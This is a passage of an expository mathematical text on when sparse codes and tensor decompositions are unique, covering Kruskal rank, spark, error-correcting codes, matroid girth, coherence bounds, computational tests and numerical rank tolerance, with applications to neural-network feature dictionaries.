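$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = I_4.$$

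The Kruskal ranks are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8 rather than the required 10, yet the decomposition is unique. If we change the last column of $B$ to $(1, 1, 0)$, every rank and Kruskal rank stays the same, but the resulting tensor has infinitely many decompositions. So no criterion based only on the ranks and Kruskal ranks of the three factors can decide uniqueness in every case.

They suspected that the condition might be necessary whenever each factor's rank equals its Kruskal rank. Stegeman (2009), in *On uniqueness conditions for Candecomp/Parafac and Indscal with full column rank*, reports that he and ten Berge later refuted this. He also proves a weaker sufficient condition for the case where the columns of $C$ are independent. It requires that $k_A$ and $k_B$ are at least 2, that $A$ or $B$ has equal rank and Kruskal rank, and that the ordinary ranks of $A$ and $B$ add up to $R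 + 2$.

Lovitz and Petrov went further in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021). Their condition uses the ordinary rank of each subset. For three factors, every set $S$ of at least two terms must satisfy

$$\mathrm{rank}(A_S) + \mathrm{rank}(B_S) + \mathrm{rank}(C_S) \ge 2|S| + 2,$$

where $A_S$ contains the columns of $A$ that belong to $S$. Kruskal's condition implies this one. The two four-term examples show what is gained: the unique one satisfies the inequality for every $S$, while in the other the terms 1, 2 and 4 have ranks $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$, where 8 is needed.

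### Computing the decomposition

Kruskal's proof gives no practical way to find the factors. In 2014 Bhaskara and colleagues offered 100 dollars to anyone who could settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for arrays that satisfy his condition. Early in 2026 the question was still open, and the best general methods were slow. That year Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, gave a randomised algorithm that looks for weighted sums of the array's slices that have unusually low rank. It uses these sums to find the columns of one factor, then finds the rest with Jennrich's method. Its running time grows exponentially with the smallest of the three Kruskal ranks and is polynomial when that rank is bounded. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan call theirs the first algorithmic proof of the theorem, but Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026),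 in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, credit Domanov and De Lathauwer with the first.

Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, then removed the exponential dependence. Her randomised algorithm combines the entries of the array into two matrices whose joint eigendecomposition assigns each term its own two-dimensional eigenspace, and it works under the weaker condition of Lovitz and Petrov. Once the factors are known, that condition can be checked in polynomial time, whereas checking Kruskal's is NP-hard. Both conditions quantify over all subsets, but the sum of the ranks in Lovitz and Petrov's is a submodular function of $S$, which can be minimised efficiently. Sivan's guarantee assumes exact real arithmetic, so it doesn't cover arrays with measurement error.

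Some arrays of rank $R$ are limits of arrays of lower rank, so sums with fewer terms come arbitrarily close to them. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that this can't happen when $k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 1$, where the right-hand side is one less than in Kruskal's condition.

### Unknown factors and known dictionaries

Kruskal's theorem and the sparse theorem are both uniqueness results, but they start from different information. In Kruskal's theorem, the array is given, the factors are unknown, and all $R$ terms contribute to the array. In the sparse theorem, the dictionary is given, but we don't know which few of its columns make up one vector $y$.

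Kruskal's theorem requires an array with at least three indices, but activation vectors collected from one layer of a neural network form the columns of a matrix $Y = AX$, which has only two. The theorem therefore can't establish that the feature directions in $A$ are unique, however high their Kruskal rank. Proving uniqueness requires another assumption, such as sparsity of $X$ when the dictionary is learned from data.

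### The minimum distance of an error-correcting code

Coding theorists call a set of permitted messages a "code". Here, "error-correcting code" means such a set, "codeword" means one of its members, and "code" still means a coefficient vector.

A linear error-correcting code is the set of vectors $x$ of length $n$ with $Ax = 0$, where the parity-check matrix $A$ is a $d \times n$ matrix over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime $q$. These vectors are called codewords, and the code's minimum distance is the smallest number of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. The difference of two codewords is also a codeword, so the minimum distance is the fewest nonzeros in any nonzero codeword, which is the spark of $A$. Bruckstein and colleagues mention this connection in their survey.

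Correcting errors in a linear code is the same sparse problem over a different field. If a sender transmits a codeword $x$, which satisfies $Ax = 0$, and noise adds an error vector $e$, the receiver can compute $A(x + e) = Ae$. The receiver then looks for the sparsest vector that $A$ maps to $Ae$. The uniqueness proof requires only subtracting vectors and counting nonzeros, so it holds over any field, and so does the converse. The receiver can therefore correct every pattern of up to $t$ errors exactly when $2t$ is less than the spark of $A$.

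The standard small example is the Hamming matrix, whose columns are the seven nonzero binary triples:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\ 0&1&1&0&0&1&1\\ 1&0&1&0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Modulo 2, no column is zero and no two are equal, so every pair is independent. Three columns can be dependent, since $011 + 101 = 110$, so the spark is 3 and the code can correct one error. The vector $(1,1,1,0,0,0,0)$ is a codeword because the first three columns sum to zero. If its fifth entry flips, the receiver computes $101$, which is the fifth column and the number 5 in binary. If entries 5 and 6 both flip, the receiver computes $101 + 110 = 011$ and wrongly corrects position 3.

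The spark depends on the field. The columns $011$, $101$ and $110$ have determinant $\pm 2$, so they are independent over the reals but dependent modulo 2. The whole Hamming matrix still has spark 3 over the reals, because $001 + 010 = 011$ holds there too. If we keep only the columns $011$, $101$, $110$ and $111$, the spark is 3 modulo 2 and 4 over the reals.

The spark of an integer matrix modulo a prime is at most its spark over the reals. The null vector of a circuit over the reals is unique up to scale, so we can choose integer entries without a common factor. Modulo the prime, some entry remains nonzero and the columns still cancel, so they are still dependent. The minimum distance of a code is therefore a lower bound on the real spark of its parity-check matrix, read as a matrix of ordinary integers. The bound can be poor. The example dictionary has spark 5 over the reals and modulo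 7, but spark 2 modulo 5, because the columns for $t = 0$ and $t = 5$ coincide.

### Full spark over a finite field

If $A$ has rank $d$, its codewords form a space of dimension $n - d$. The Singleton bound limits the minimum distance to the length minus the dimension plus one, which is $n - (n - d) + 1 = d + 1$, the same as the bound on the spark. Codes that attain this bound are called maximum-distance-separable, and their parity-check matrices are the full-spark matrices over the field.

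Over the reals a full-spark matrix can have any number of columns. Over a field with $q$ elements it can't. Take $d \ge 2$, choose any $d - 2$ of the columns and treat vectors as equal if they differ by a combination of the chosen ones. This leaves a space of two dimensions, in which the other $n - d + 2$ columns must be pairwise non-parallel. A plane over the field has only $q + 1$ directions, so

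$$n \le q + d - 1.$$

For the Hamming matrix, $q = 2$ and $d = 3$, so the limit is four columns and seven binary columns cannot have spark 4.

The true limit is usually lower. Vandermonde columns for all $q$ values of $t$, together with the column $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$, give $q + 1$ columns with full spark. Segre conjectured in 1955 that for $2 \le d < q$ no larger set with full spark exists, except that $q + 2$ columns are possible when $q$ is even and $d$ is 3 or $q - 1$. Simeon Ball proved this in 2012 for fields with a prime number of elements. When $d \ge q$, the maximum is $d + 1$ columns. These limits don't apply to real activation spaces, because a real plane has infinitely many directions.

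Decoding methods do carry over. Error-correcting codes with Vandermonde parity checks belong to the Reed–Solomon family, and their classical decoder finds the errors by solving linear equations. It works over the reals as well, where it is essentially a method that Prony published in 1795. Take $y = (2, 8, 20, 44)$, the vector on which ℓ1 minimisation missed the code with two nonzeros. If $y$ is a combination of the columns for two values of $t$, let $t^2 + pt + q$ now be the polynomial that vanishes at both. Successive entries of $y$ are sums of successive powers of $t$ with the same coefficients, so

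$$20 + 8p + 2q = 0, \qquad 44 + 20p + 8q = 0.$$

The solution is $p = -3$ and $q = 2$, so the polynomial is $t^2 - 3t + 2$, which has roots 1 and 2. These roots correspond to $a_2$ and $a_3$, the correct support. The method finds the support without searching over pairs, but it needs columns made of successive powers, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary dictionaries.

### Girth and what matroid theory adds

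A matroid is a finite set together with a rule for which of its subsets count as independent. The rule must satisfy three axioms that hold for linear independence: the empty set is independent, every subset of an independent set is independent, and a smaller independent set can always be enlarged by some element of a larger one and stay independent. The columns of any matrix form a matroid under linear independence. A matroid's girth is the size of its smallest circuit, or minimal dependent set, so for a matrix the girth is the spark, as Bruckstein and colleagues note.

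The name "girth" comes from graph theory, where it means the length of the shortest cycle. We can give each edge of a graph a direction and represent it by a column with $1$ at its start, $-1$ at its end and zeros elsewhere. A code is a flow along the edges, and $y$ is the net outflow at each vertex. The circuits are exactly the cycles of the graph, so we can find the spark by looking for the shortest cycle instead of computing determinants. For example, the Petersen graph has 10 vertices and 15 edges, and its shortest cycle has five edges. Its dictionary therefore has spark 5, and every flow along at most two edges is the unique sparsest flow with the same net outflows.

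Matroid theory also offers duality. Write a basis of the null vectors of $A$ as the rows of a new matrix $N$. If $A$ has rank $d$, a set of $d$ columns of $A$ is independent exactly when the other $n - d$ columns of $N$ are. For the example dictionary, the two null vectors found earlier give

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-4&6&-4&1&0\\ 0&1&-4&6&-4&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No two columns of $N$ are parallel, which confirms that the dictionary has full spark. Each of the dictionary's fifteen four-by-four determinants is, in absolute value, 12 times the matching two-by-two determinant of $N$. When a dictionary has only a few more columns than dimensions, checking the smaller determinants is often the easier way to test for full spark.

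## Finding or bounding the spark of a given dictionary

The uniqueness theorem applies to a code with $k$ nonzeros if the spark exceeds $2k$, so a lower bound on the spark is often enough. Computing the exact spark can take a huge number of rank tests, so quicker checks should come first. Finding two or three linearly dependent columns can make a longer search unnecessary. If the dictionary comes from a known construction, its spark may already be known. The angles between columns give a lower bound for any dictionary.

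### Dependencies among two or three columns

One pass over the columns finds any zero columns, which can then be deleted. To find parallel columns, one can scale every column to length 1, flip signs so that each column's first nonzero entry is positive, and sort the columns, which puts parallel ones next to each other. If there are any, the spark is 2 and the theorem covers only the zero code.

Next we check whether any column is a combination of two others. If no two columns are parallel, $a_i$, $a_j$ and $a_l$ are dependent exactly when $a_j$ and $a_l$ become parallel after we subtract from each its component along $a_i$. We can therefore repeat the parallel test $n$ times, removing the component along a different column each time. With 131,072 columns, we compute about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ projected columns instead of checking $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ triples.

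Dictionaries of features can easily contain such triples. Suppose three columns stand for "red", "square" and "red square", and the third is the sum of the first two. If no columns are zero or parallel, the spark is 3, and the theorem covers only 1-sparse codes. Uniqueness can already fail at $k = 2$, since two units of "red" plus one of "square" give the same vector as one unit of "red" plus one of "red square". The spark is a property of the whole dictionary, so this one triple limits what the theorem can guarantee even for codes that use none of its columns.

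Deleting "red" and "square" and keeping only the compound features doesn't necessarily help. With two colours and two shapes,

$$(\text{red} + \text{square}) - (\text{red} + \text{circle}) - (\text{blue} + \text{square}) + (\text{blue} + \text{circle}) = 0,$$

so the four compound columns are dependent. The spark is then at most 4, which still allows only $k = 1$. Deleting the compound columns instead removes all these dependencies if the four simple directions are independent, but codes over the smaller dictionary can no longer use "red square" as a single feature.

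### Families with known spark

If the entries of $A$ are independent draws from continuous distributions, $A$ has full spark with probability 1. Each $d \times d$ determinant is a nonzero polynomial in the entries, so it vanishes with probability 0. There are finitely many determinants, so with probability 1 none of them vanishes. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011), in *Full Spark Frames*, credit Blumensath and Davies with a proof. The argument needs only that the entries have a joint probability density, so they don't have to be independent.

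The probability-1 statement about random matrices fails for discrete entries. Two columns of random signs in 20 dimensions are parallel with probability $2^{-19}$, so 2,000 such columns contain about four parallel pairs on average. The statement also doesn't apply to a trained dictionary, which isn't a random draw of this kind. Training may push some columns towards a dependency, as in the "red square" example.

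Some deterministic constructions come with a proof. Vandermonde matrices with distinct values of $t$ have full spark, by the determinant used for the example dictionary. The discrete Fourier matrix of size $N$ has the entry $\omega^{jl}$ in row $j$ and column $l$, where $\omega = e^{-2\pi i/N}$ and both indices run from 0 to $N - 1$. Its first $d$ rows form a Vandermonde matrix, so they have full spark. (The entries are complex, but the uniqueness theorem holds over any field.)

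Other choices of rows may not give full spark. For $N = 4$, rows 0 and 2 have the same entries in columns 0 and 2, so the spark is only 2. Chebotarëv proved that when $N$ is prime, every square submatrix of the Fourier matrix is invertible, so any choice of rows gives full spark. Alexeev and colleagues show that when $N$ is a prime power, the rows give full spark exactly when their numbers are spread as evenly as possible over the remainders modulo $m$, for each divisor $m$ of $N$. In the $N = 4$ example, rows 0 and 2 violate this condition for $m = 2$ because both are even. The condition is necessary for every $N$ but not always sufficient. For $N = 10$, rows 0, 1, 3 and 4 are evenly spread, yet columns 0, 1, 2 and 6 are dependent on those rows.

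Structure can also keep the spark low. The Kronecker product $A \otimes B$ has one column for each pair of a column $a_i$ of $A$ and a column $b_j$ of $B$, and its entries are all products of an entry of $a_i$ with an entry of $b_j$. Jokar and Mehrmann (2008), in *Sparse representation of solutions of Kronecker product systems*, prove that if both factors have dependent columns, then

$$\mathrm{spark}(A \otimes B) = \min\{\mathrm{spark}(A), \mathrm{spark}(B)\}.$$

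The spark can't be larger, because combining a single column of $A$ with a dependent set from $B$ gives an equally large dependent set, and the same works with the roles exchanged. For the other direction, suppose that a null vector uses fewer columns than either spark, and group its terms by the column of $B$:

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i x_{ij}\, a_i\Big) \otimes b_j = 0.$$

The $b_j$ that occur are too few to be linearly dependent, so every inner sum is zero. The columns of $A$ in each inner sum are also too few to be linearly dependent, so every coefficient is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

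The Kronecker product of the example dictionary with itself has 36 columns in 16 dimensions. Its spark is still 5, although full spark would be 17, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to $k = 2$, rather than $k = 8$. Jokar and Mehrmann's uniqueness condition for these products wrongly allows $k$ to equal half the spark.

### Bounds from null vectors and from angles

The number of nonzeros in any nonzero vector $h$ with $Ah = 0$ is an upper bound on the spark. If $A$ has rank $d$, we can choose $d$ independent columns and write any other column as a combination of them, which gives such a vector with at most $d + 1$ nonzeros. To look for sparser ones, we can fix the coefficient of one column at 1 and minimise the sum of the absolute values of the others, subject to $Ah = 0$. Doing this for every column takes $n$ linear programs. Each solution gives an upper bound, but the smallest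 may still exceed the spark.

If all null vectors are multiples of one nonzero vector, as when $n = d + 1$ and the rank is $d$, the spark is the number of nonzero entries in that vector.

For a lower bound we can use the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. Scale the columns to length 1 and let $h$ be a null vector with $s$ nonzeros, of which $h_i$ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product of $Ah = 0$ with $a_i$ gives

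$$|h_i| = \Big|\sum_{j \ne i} h_j\, a_i^\top a_j\Big| \le (s - 1)\,\mu\,|h_i|,$$

because at most $s - 1$ terms of the sum are nonzero. Dividing by $|h_i|$ gives $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$, and so

$$\mathrm{spark}(A) \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}.$$

This takes one inner product for each pair of columns, about $8.6 \times 10^9$ for 131,072 columns, which is practical.

The bound is sometimes exact, as in the following example with 16 columns in six dimensions. The six coordinates are labeled by the six pairs of numbers from 1 to 4. Each number has four columns, which are zero outside the three coordinates whose pairs contain that number. On those three coordinates, the entries are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, all divided by $\sqrt3$. Two columns for the same number have inner product $-1/3$. Two columns for different numbers are both nonzero in exactly one coordinate, so their inner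 product is $\pm 1/3$. The coherence is therefore $1/3$, and the spark is at least 4. It is exactly 4 because the four columns for any one number add up to zero.

This dictionary belongs to a family called Steiner equiangular tight frames, which Mixon (2012) studies in *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory*. Their coherence is the lowest possible for their dimensions, but their spark is small. So low coherence guarantees some minimum spark, but the spark can still be far from full.

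Coherence can't certify a large spark in any case. For every dictionary with $n > d$, the Welch bound, which Mixon derives, says that

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d(n - 1)}}.$$

With 10,000 columns in 1,000 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.03, so $1 + 1/\mu$ is at most about 34.3. Even with the lowest possible coherence, this bound guarantees uniqueness only for $k \le 17$, whereas full spark would guarantee it for $k \le 500$. In general, the largest $k$ the coherence bound can guarantee grows like the square root of the dimension, which Mixon calls the "square-root bottleneck".

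Using several cosines instead of only the largest can improve the coherence bound. The Babel function $\mu_1(p)$ is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one column and $p$ others. The same proof gives $\mu_1(s - 1) \ge 1$ for any null vector with $s$ nonzeros, so the spark is at least the smallest $p$ with $\mu_1(p - 1) \ge 1$. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (Zhao, 2012) describes this bound and several refinements. If each column has a cosine of 0.2 with one other column and at most 0.1 with the rest, the coherence bound is 6 but the Babel bound is at least 10.

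*An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* adds up the largest cosines in the whole dictionary, whether or not they share a column. The resulting bound is never better than the one from the Babel function, but the two are equal in the paper's example, a dictionary made of the $d$ coordinate directions and one further column, $(0.8, c, \dots, c)$ with $c = 0.6/\sqrt{d - 1}$. For $d = 101$, coherence gives 2.25, so the spark is at least 3, and the sum of cosines raises this bound to 6. The true spark is 102, because the dictionary has only one null vector up to scale and all 102 entries of that vector are nonzero.

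Coherence also depends on the choice of basis, but the spark doesn't, so the coherence of $MA$ gives a valid lower bound on the spark of $A$ for every invertible $M$. Zhao uses this to look for better bounds, though a change of basis may not improve the result. For the example dictionary, a change of basis that makes the rows orthonormal lowers the coherence from 0.9986 to 0.799 and raises the bound from 2.001 to 2.25. Since the spark is an integer, both bounds show only that it is at least 3.

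### The identity joined to a Hadamard matrix

A Hadamard matrix has entries $\pm 1$ and orthogonal columns. Let $H$ be the $64 \times 64$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$, both numbered from 0 to 63, is

$$H_{ij} = \tfrac18 (-1)^{b(i,j)},$$

where $b(i,j)$ counts the binary digits in which $i$ and $j$ both have a 1. The factor $\tfrac18$ makes the columns $h_0, \dots, h_{63}$ orthonormal. Joining $H$ to the identity matrix, with columns $e_0, \dots, e_{63}$, gives a dictionary of 128 columns in 64 dimensions.

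Two columns from the same half are orthogonal, and two from different halves have inner product $\pm\tfrac18$. So $\mu = \tfrac18$, and the coherence bound is $1 + 8 = 9$. The Babel function also gives 9, since each column has an inner product of size $\tfrac18$ with 64 others.

A pair of orthonormal bases allows a better bound. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ be the two bases, and let $y$ be a vector of length 1 with $y = \Phi\alpha = \Psi\beta$, where $\alpha$ has $p$ nonzeros and $\beta$ has $q$. Then

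$$1 = y^\top y = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \beta_j\, \phi_i^\top \psi_j \le \mu \sum_i |\alpha_i| \sum_j |\beta_j| \le \mu \sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{q}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have length 1. So $pq \ge 1/\mu^2$, and since $p + q \ge 2\sqrt{pq}$,

$$p + q \ge \frac{2}{\mu}.$$

This is the uncertainty principle that Elad and Bruckstein (2002) prove in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, by which no nonzero vector can be very sparse in both bases at once. A nonzero null vector of the joined dictionary consists of coefficients $\alpha$ and $-\beta$ with $\Phi\alpha = \Psi\beta$. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the same vector in the two bases, they have at least $2/\mu$ nonzeros in total. The spark of the Hadamard dictionary is therefore at least 16.

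An explicit null vector shows that it is exactly 16. Add up the eight columns of $H$ whose numbers are multiples of 8. In rows 0 to 7 every term is $+\tfrac18$, because the row number has ones only in its last three binary digits and the column number only in its first three. In every other row, four terms are positive and four are negative. Hence

$$h_0 + h_8 + h_{16} + \dots + h_{56} = e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_7.$$

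Moving all terms of the equation to one side gives a null vector with 16 nonzeros. The theorem therefore covers $k \le 7$, compared with $k \le 32$ for a full-spark dictionary in 64 dimensions. Uniqueness fails at $k = 8$ because the two sides of the equation give different sparsest codes for the same vector.

Replacing $H$ with the 64-point Fourier matrix, scaled so that its columns have length 1, gives the same numbers. The Fourier transform of eight evenly spaced spikes is also eight evenly spaced spikes, which again gives a null vector with 16 nonzeros. But Alexeev and colleagues prove that when the size is prime, the identity joined to the Fourier matrix has full spark.

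| Identity joined to | $1 + 1/\mu$ | $2/\mu$ | Spark | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-point Hadamard matrix | 9 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 64-point Fourier matrix | 9 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 67-point Fourier matrix | 9.2 | 16.4 | 68 | 33 |

The three dictionaries have almost the same coherence, but the spark of the last is more than four times that of the others. When a coherence bound is below $2k$, uniform uniqueness may still hold, so the next step is to look for a sparse null vector or a proof based on the dictionary's structure.

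### Searching all sets of columns

If none of the above determines the spark, one can test sets of columns in order of increasing size and stop at the first dependent set. A lower bound lets the search skip the smaller sizes. For the Hadamard dictionary, the search could have started with sets of 16.

The number of sets soon becomes too large to check. A dictionary with 131,072 columns has about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ sets of four columns, and computing the rank of each would take about 390 years at a billion computations per second. If every set were linearly independent, the spark would be at least 5, and the theorem would cover $k \le 2$. Checking the $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ sets of five would take about ten million years and could raise the lower bound on the spark to 6, but the theorem would still cover only $k \le 2$. Covering $k = 3$ requires checking sets of six, of which there are $7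 \times 10^{27}$.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that deciding whether a matrix has a circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete.

*Efficient Algorithms for Verifying Kruskal Rank in Sparse Linear Regression* (Zhou, 2025) gives a randomised algorithm that tests whether the Kruskal rank is at least a given number $r$, and does so faster than testing every set of columns. It uses the same split as the converse of the uniqueness theorem. If some set of at most $r$ columns is dependent, then two different combinations of at most $\lceil r/2 \rceil$ columns each give the same vector. The algorithm stores the shorter combinations in a hash table, which places equal vectors in the same slot. It then looks up the longer ones and treats any match as a dependency.

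This requires a finite list of possible coefficients. Over the binary field the only nonzero coefficient is 1, and the running time is of order $dr \cdot n^{\lceil r/2 \rceil}$, so the exponent of $n$ is about half that of an exhaustive search. Over a field with $q$ elements, $n(q - 1)$ takes the place of $n$. For integer matrices with entries of size at most $m$, Zhou shows that any dependency among at most $r$ columns has a version with integer coefficients of size at most

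$$M = \big((r - 1)!\, m^{r-1}\big)^2,$$

and gives a running time of order $dr \cdot (nM)^{\lceil r/2 \rceil}$. The algorithm always reports a Kruskal rank below $r$ when that is the case. If the Kruskal rank is at least $r$, it says so with probability at least 0.99, since different vectors occasionally land in the same slot.

The factor $M$ can cancel the whole gain. For 131,072 columns with entries $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and $r = 5$, $M$ is 576 and $(nM)^3$ is about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$, slightly more than the number of sets of five. The square in $M$ is unnecessary, because Cramer's rule gives integer coefficients of size at most $(r - 1)!\, m^{r-1}$. This reduces $M$ from 576 to 24 and $(nM)^3$ to $3.1 \times 10^{19}$. With 8-bit entries, where $m = 127$, even the smaller bound on the coefficients is about six billion, and exhaustive search is faster.

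Zhou reports no experiments. The printed pseudocode for integer matrices empties its hash tables for each new set of columns. This looks like a mistake, because the algorithm could then never match two different sets.

For an integer dictionary, the finite-field version is more promising. The spark modulo a prime is never larger than the spark over the reals, so a dictionary that passes modulo 3 also passes over the reals, but one that fails modulo 3 may still pass over the reals. With 131,072 columns and $r = 5$, the test modulo 3 requires storing about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ combinations of two columns and looking up $3 \times 10^{15}$ combinations of three, which would take about five weeks at a billion lookups per second.

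### Rounding and the rank tolerance

All of this assumes exact entries, but a computer usually stores rounded ones. Alexeev and colleagues prove that every matrix is arbitrarily close to one with full spark, so rounding often makes a dependent set of columns independent.

Take "red" as $(2, 3, 6)/7$, "square" as $(3, -6, 2)/7$ and "red square" as their sum, scaled to length 1. To three decimal places the columns are

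$$(0.286,\ 0.429,\ 0.857), \quad (0.429,\ -0.857,\ 0.286), \quad (0.505,\ -0.303,\ 0.808).$$

The original columns are dependent, but the rounded ones have determinant $-0.000505$, so they are independent. This example contradicts Zhou's claim that irrational entries can be approximated by rational ones without affecting the correctness guarantee. Multiplying the rounded entries by 1,000 gives an integer matrix with determinant $-505{,}000$. The algorithm would most likely report a Kruskal rank of 3, which is right for the integer matrix but wrong for the original columns.

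Numerical software therefore tests a set of columns for dependence by computing its singular values, rather than by checking whether a determinant is exactly zero. The smallest singular value is the shortest length that a combination of the columns can have when the squares of its coefficients add up to 1, so it is zero for a dependent set. The software counts a singular value as zero if it is below some tolerance, and the computed spark depends on the tolerance chosen.

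For the three rounded columns, the smallest singular value is about 0.00036. The columns of the example dictionary for $t = 2, 3, 4, 5$, scaled to length 1, are independent, and their smallest singular value is about 0.00054. With a tolerance of 0.001, both sets count as dependent, so the computed spark of the example dictionary falls from 5 to 4 and the largest $k$ from 2 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both sets count as independent, so the dependency behind "red square" is missed. Only a tolerance between the two singular values classifies both sets correctly, and the rounded numbers alone give no way to choose it.

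A common default tolerance for testing linear dependence is close to the precision of the number format, around $10^{-15}$ for double precision. If a dictionary is stored in single precision and converted to double precision before the test, it keeps rounding errors of around $10^{-8}$. The test can then classify exactly dependent columns as independent.

One can still prove independence numerically. Rounding changes the smallest singular value by at most the norm of the matrix of rounding errors, so if the computed value exceeds this norm, the original columns are independent. In double precision, 0.00054 is far above the error, so the four columns of the example dictionary are independent. This method can't prove dependence, because independent columns can also have a tiny singular value. Rank computations on rounded data can therefore establish lower bounds on the spark, but an upper bound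 below $d + 1$ requires an exact null vector, which can come from integer or symbolic arithmetic or from knowing how the dictionary was built.

Changing the tolerance also changes what is being tested. If a learned "red square" direction differs from the sum of "red" and "square" by one part in a million, the three columns are independent and the exact spark may well be full. By the theorem, the codes are then unique, even though two of them give almost identical vectors. Alexeev and colleagues likewise caution that the square submatrices of their own constructions are all invertible but may be badly conditioned. When the activations contain errors, the smallest singular value is more informative than the spark, and a guarantee has to include a margin for noise.

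## Judging a code that has too many nonzeros for the theorem

When a code has at least half as many nonzeros as the spark, the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine whether it is the only sparsest code of its vector. In the four-column dictionary with spark 4, for example, some codes with two nonzeros are the only sparsest codes of their vectors and others are tied with another code, even when they use the same two columns.

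A code is unique here if it is the only sparsest code of its vector. Whether all codes with $k$ nonzeros are unique, whether all codes on one particular support are, and whether one particular code is are separate questions. The spark fully settles only the first. If some code with $k$ nonzeros is not unique, a given support or code needs its own test.

### Testing one support

Let $S$ be a set of positions. Every code with support $S$ is the unique sparsest solution of its linear system if and only if each nonzero null vector has more nonzeros outside $S$ than inside it.

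To prove this, let $x$ have support $S$. Any other code for the same vector is $x - h$ for some null vector $h$. Outside $S$, $x - h$ equals $-h$, so the new code gains one nonzero for each nonzero of $h$ there. Inside $S$, it can lose a nonzero only where $h$ is nonzero. So if $h$ has more nonzeros outside $S$ than inside, $x - h$ has more nonzeros than $x$.

For the converse, suppose that some null vector $h$ has at least as many nonzeros inside $S$ as outside. Let $x$ equal $h$ wherever $h$ is nonzero in $S$, 1 at the remaining positions of $S$, and 0 outside $S$. Subtracting $h$ from $x$ removes a nonzero at each position in $S$ where $h$ is nonzero and adds one at each such position outside $S$, so $x - h$ has no more nonzeros than $x$.

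There are infinitely many null vectors, but it is enough to check one for each circuit. Suppose that $h$ fails the test and its support is not a circuit. The support then contains a smaller circuit, which gives a null vector $g$ that is not a multiple of $h$. For each position in the support of $h$, exactly one nonzero combination of $h$ and $g$, up to scale, is zero there. Let $m$ be the number of distinct combinations that arise this way. No nonzero combination is zero at every position, so $m \ge 2$. For each of the $m$ combinations, let its difference be the number of nonzeros inside $S$ minus the number outside. Each position is zero in exactly one combination, so the $m$ differences add up to $m - 1$ times the difference for $h$, which is not negative. At least one of the combinations therefore fails the test too, and its support is smaller than that of $h$. Repeating the step leads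 to a null vector that fails the test and whose support is a circuit.

The test is most useful when a dictionary has a few small circuits. Suppose that "red", "square" and "red square" form a circuit in 1,000 dimensions, and that every other circuit has 1,001 columns. The triple limits the theorem to codes with one nonzero. But a support with at most 500 columns passes the test against every large circuit, and it also passes against the triple if it contains at most one of those three columns. All codes on such a support are unique.

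The edge dictionary of the Petersen graph has spark 5, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for flows along at most two edges. But every flow along the three edges that meet at one vertex is also the unique sparsest flow with its net outflows, because a cycle through that vertex uses exactly two of those edges and at least three others.

For a full-spark dictionary with $n > d$, the test adds nothing to the theorem. Every set of $d + 1$ columns is a circuit, so any support of size $k \le d$ lies inside one. That circuit has $d + 1 - k$ columns outside the support, which is more than $k$ only if $2k$ is below the spark, $d + 1$. Every support too large for the theorem therefore carries some code with a rival, that is, another code for the same vector with no more nonzeros. This argument does not determine how many codes on the support have rivals.

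### Almost every code on a support

If $k$ is at most $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 2$, then on every support of size $k$, all codes except a set of measure zero are unique. This property, called generic uniqueness, allows nearly twice as many nonzeros as the theorem does.

Let $S$ be a support of size $k$. Its columns are independent, because $k$ is below the spark. A code $x$ on $S$ has a rival only if $Ax$ lies in the span of some other set $T$ of at most $k$ columns. For each $T$, the codes on $S$ that satisfy this condition form a linear subspace of the $k$-dimensional space of coefficients. If each of these subspaces is smaller than the whole space, their union has measure zero, because there are only finitely many sets $T$.

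The only remaining case is a set $T$ whose span contains the span of $S$. Since $T$ has at most $k$ columns, it must have exactly $k$ and span the same space. It also differs from $S$, so it has a column outside $S$ that lies in the span of $S$. Adding that column to $S$ gives $k + 1$ dependent columns. But $k + 1$ is less than the spark, so no such $T$ exists.

No higher limit works for every support. A smallest circuit has $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ columns. Removing any one of them leaves $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 1$ independent columns, whose span is the same whichever column is removed. Every vector with a code on one of these supports therefore has a code on each of the others, so at $k = \mathrm{spark}(A) - 1$ no code on such a support is unique.

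| Dictionary | Spark | Largest $k$ with every code unique | Largest $k$ with almost every code unique on each support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six example columns, $d = 4$ | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Identity and Hadamard, $d = 64$ | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Gaussian, $64 \times 128$ | 65 | 32 | 63 |
| Full spark, $d = 1{,}000$ | 1,001 | 500 | 999 |

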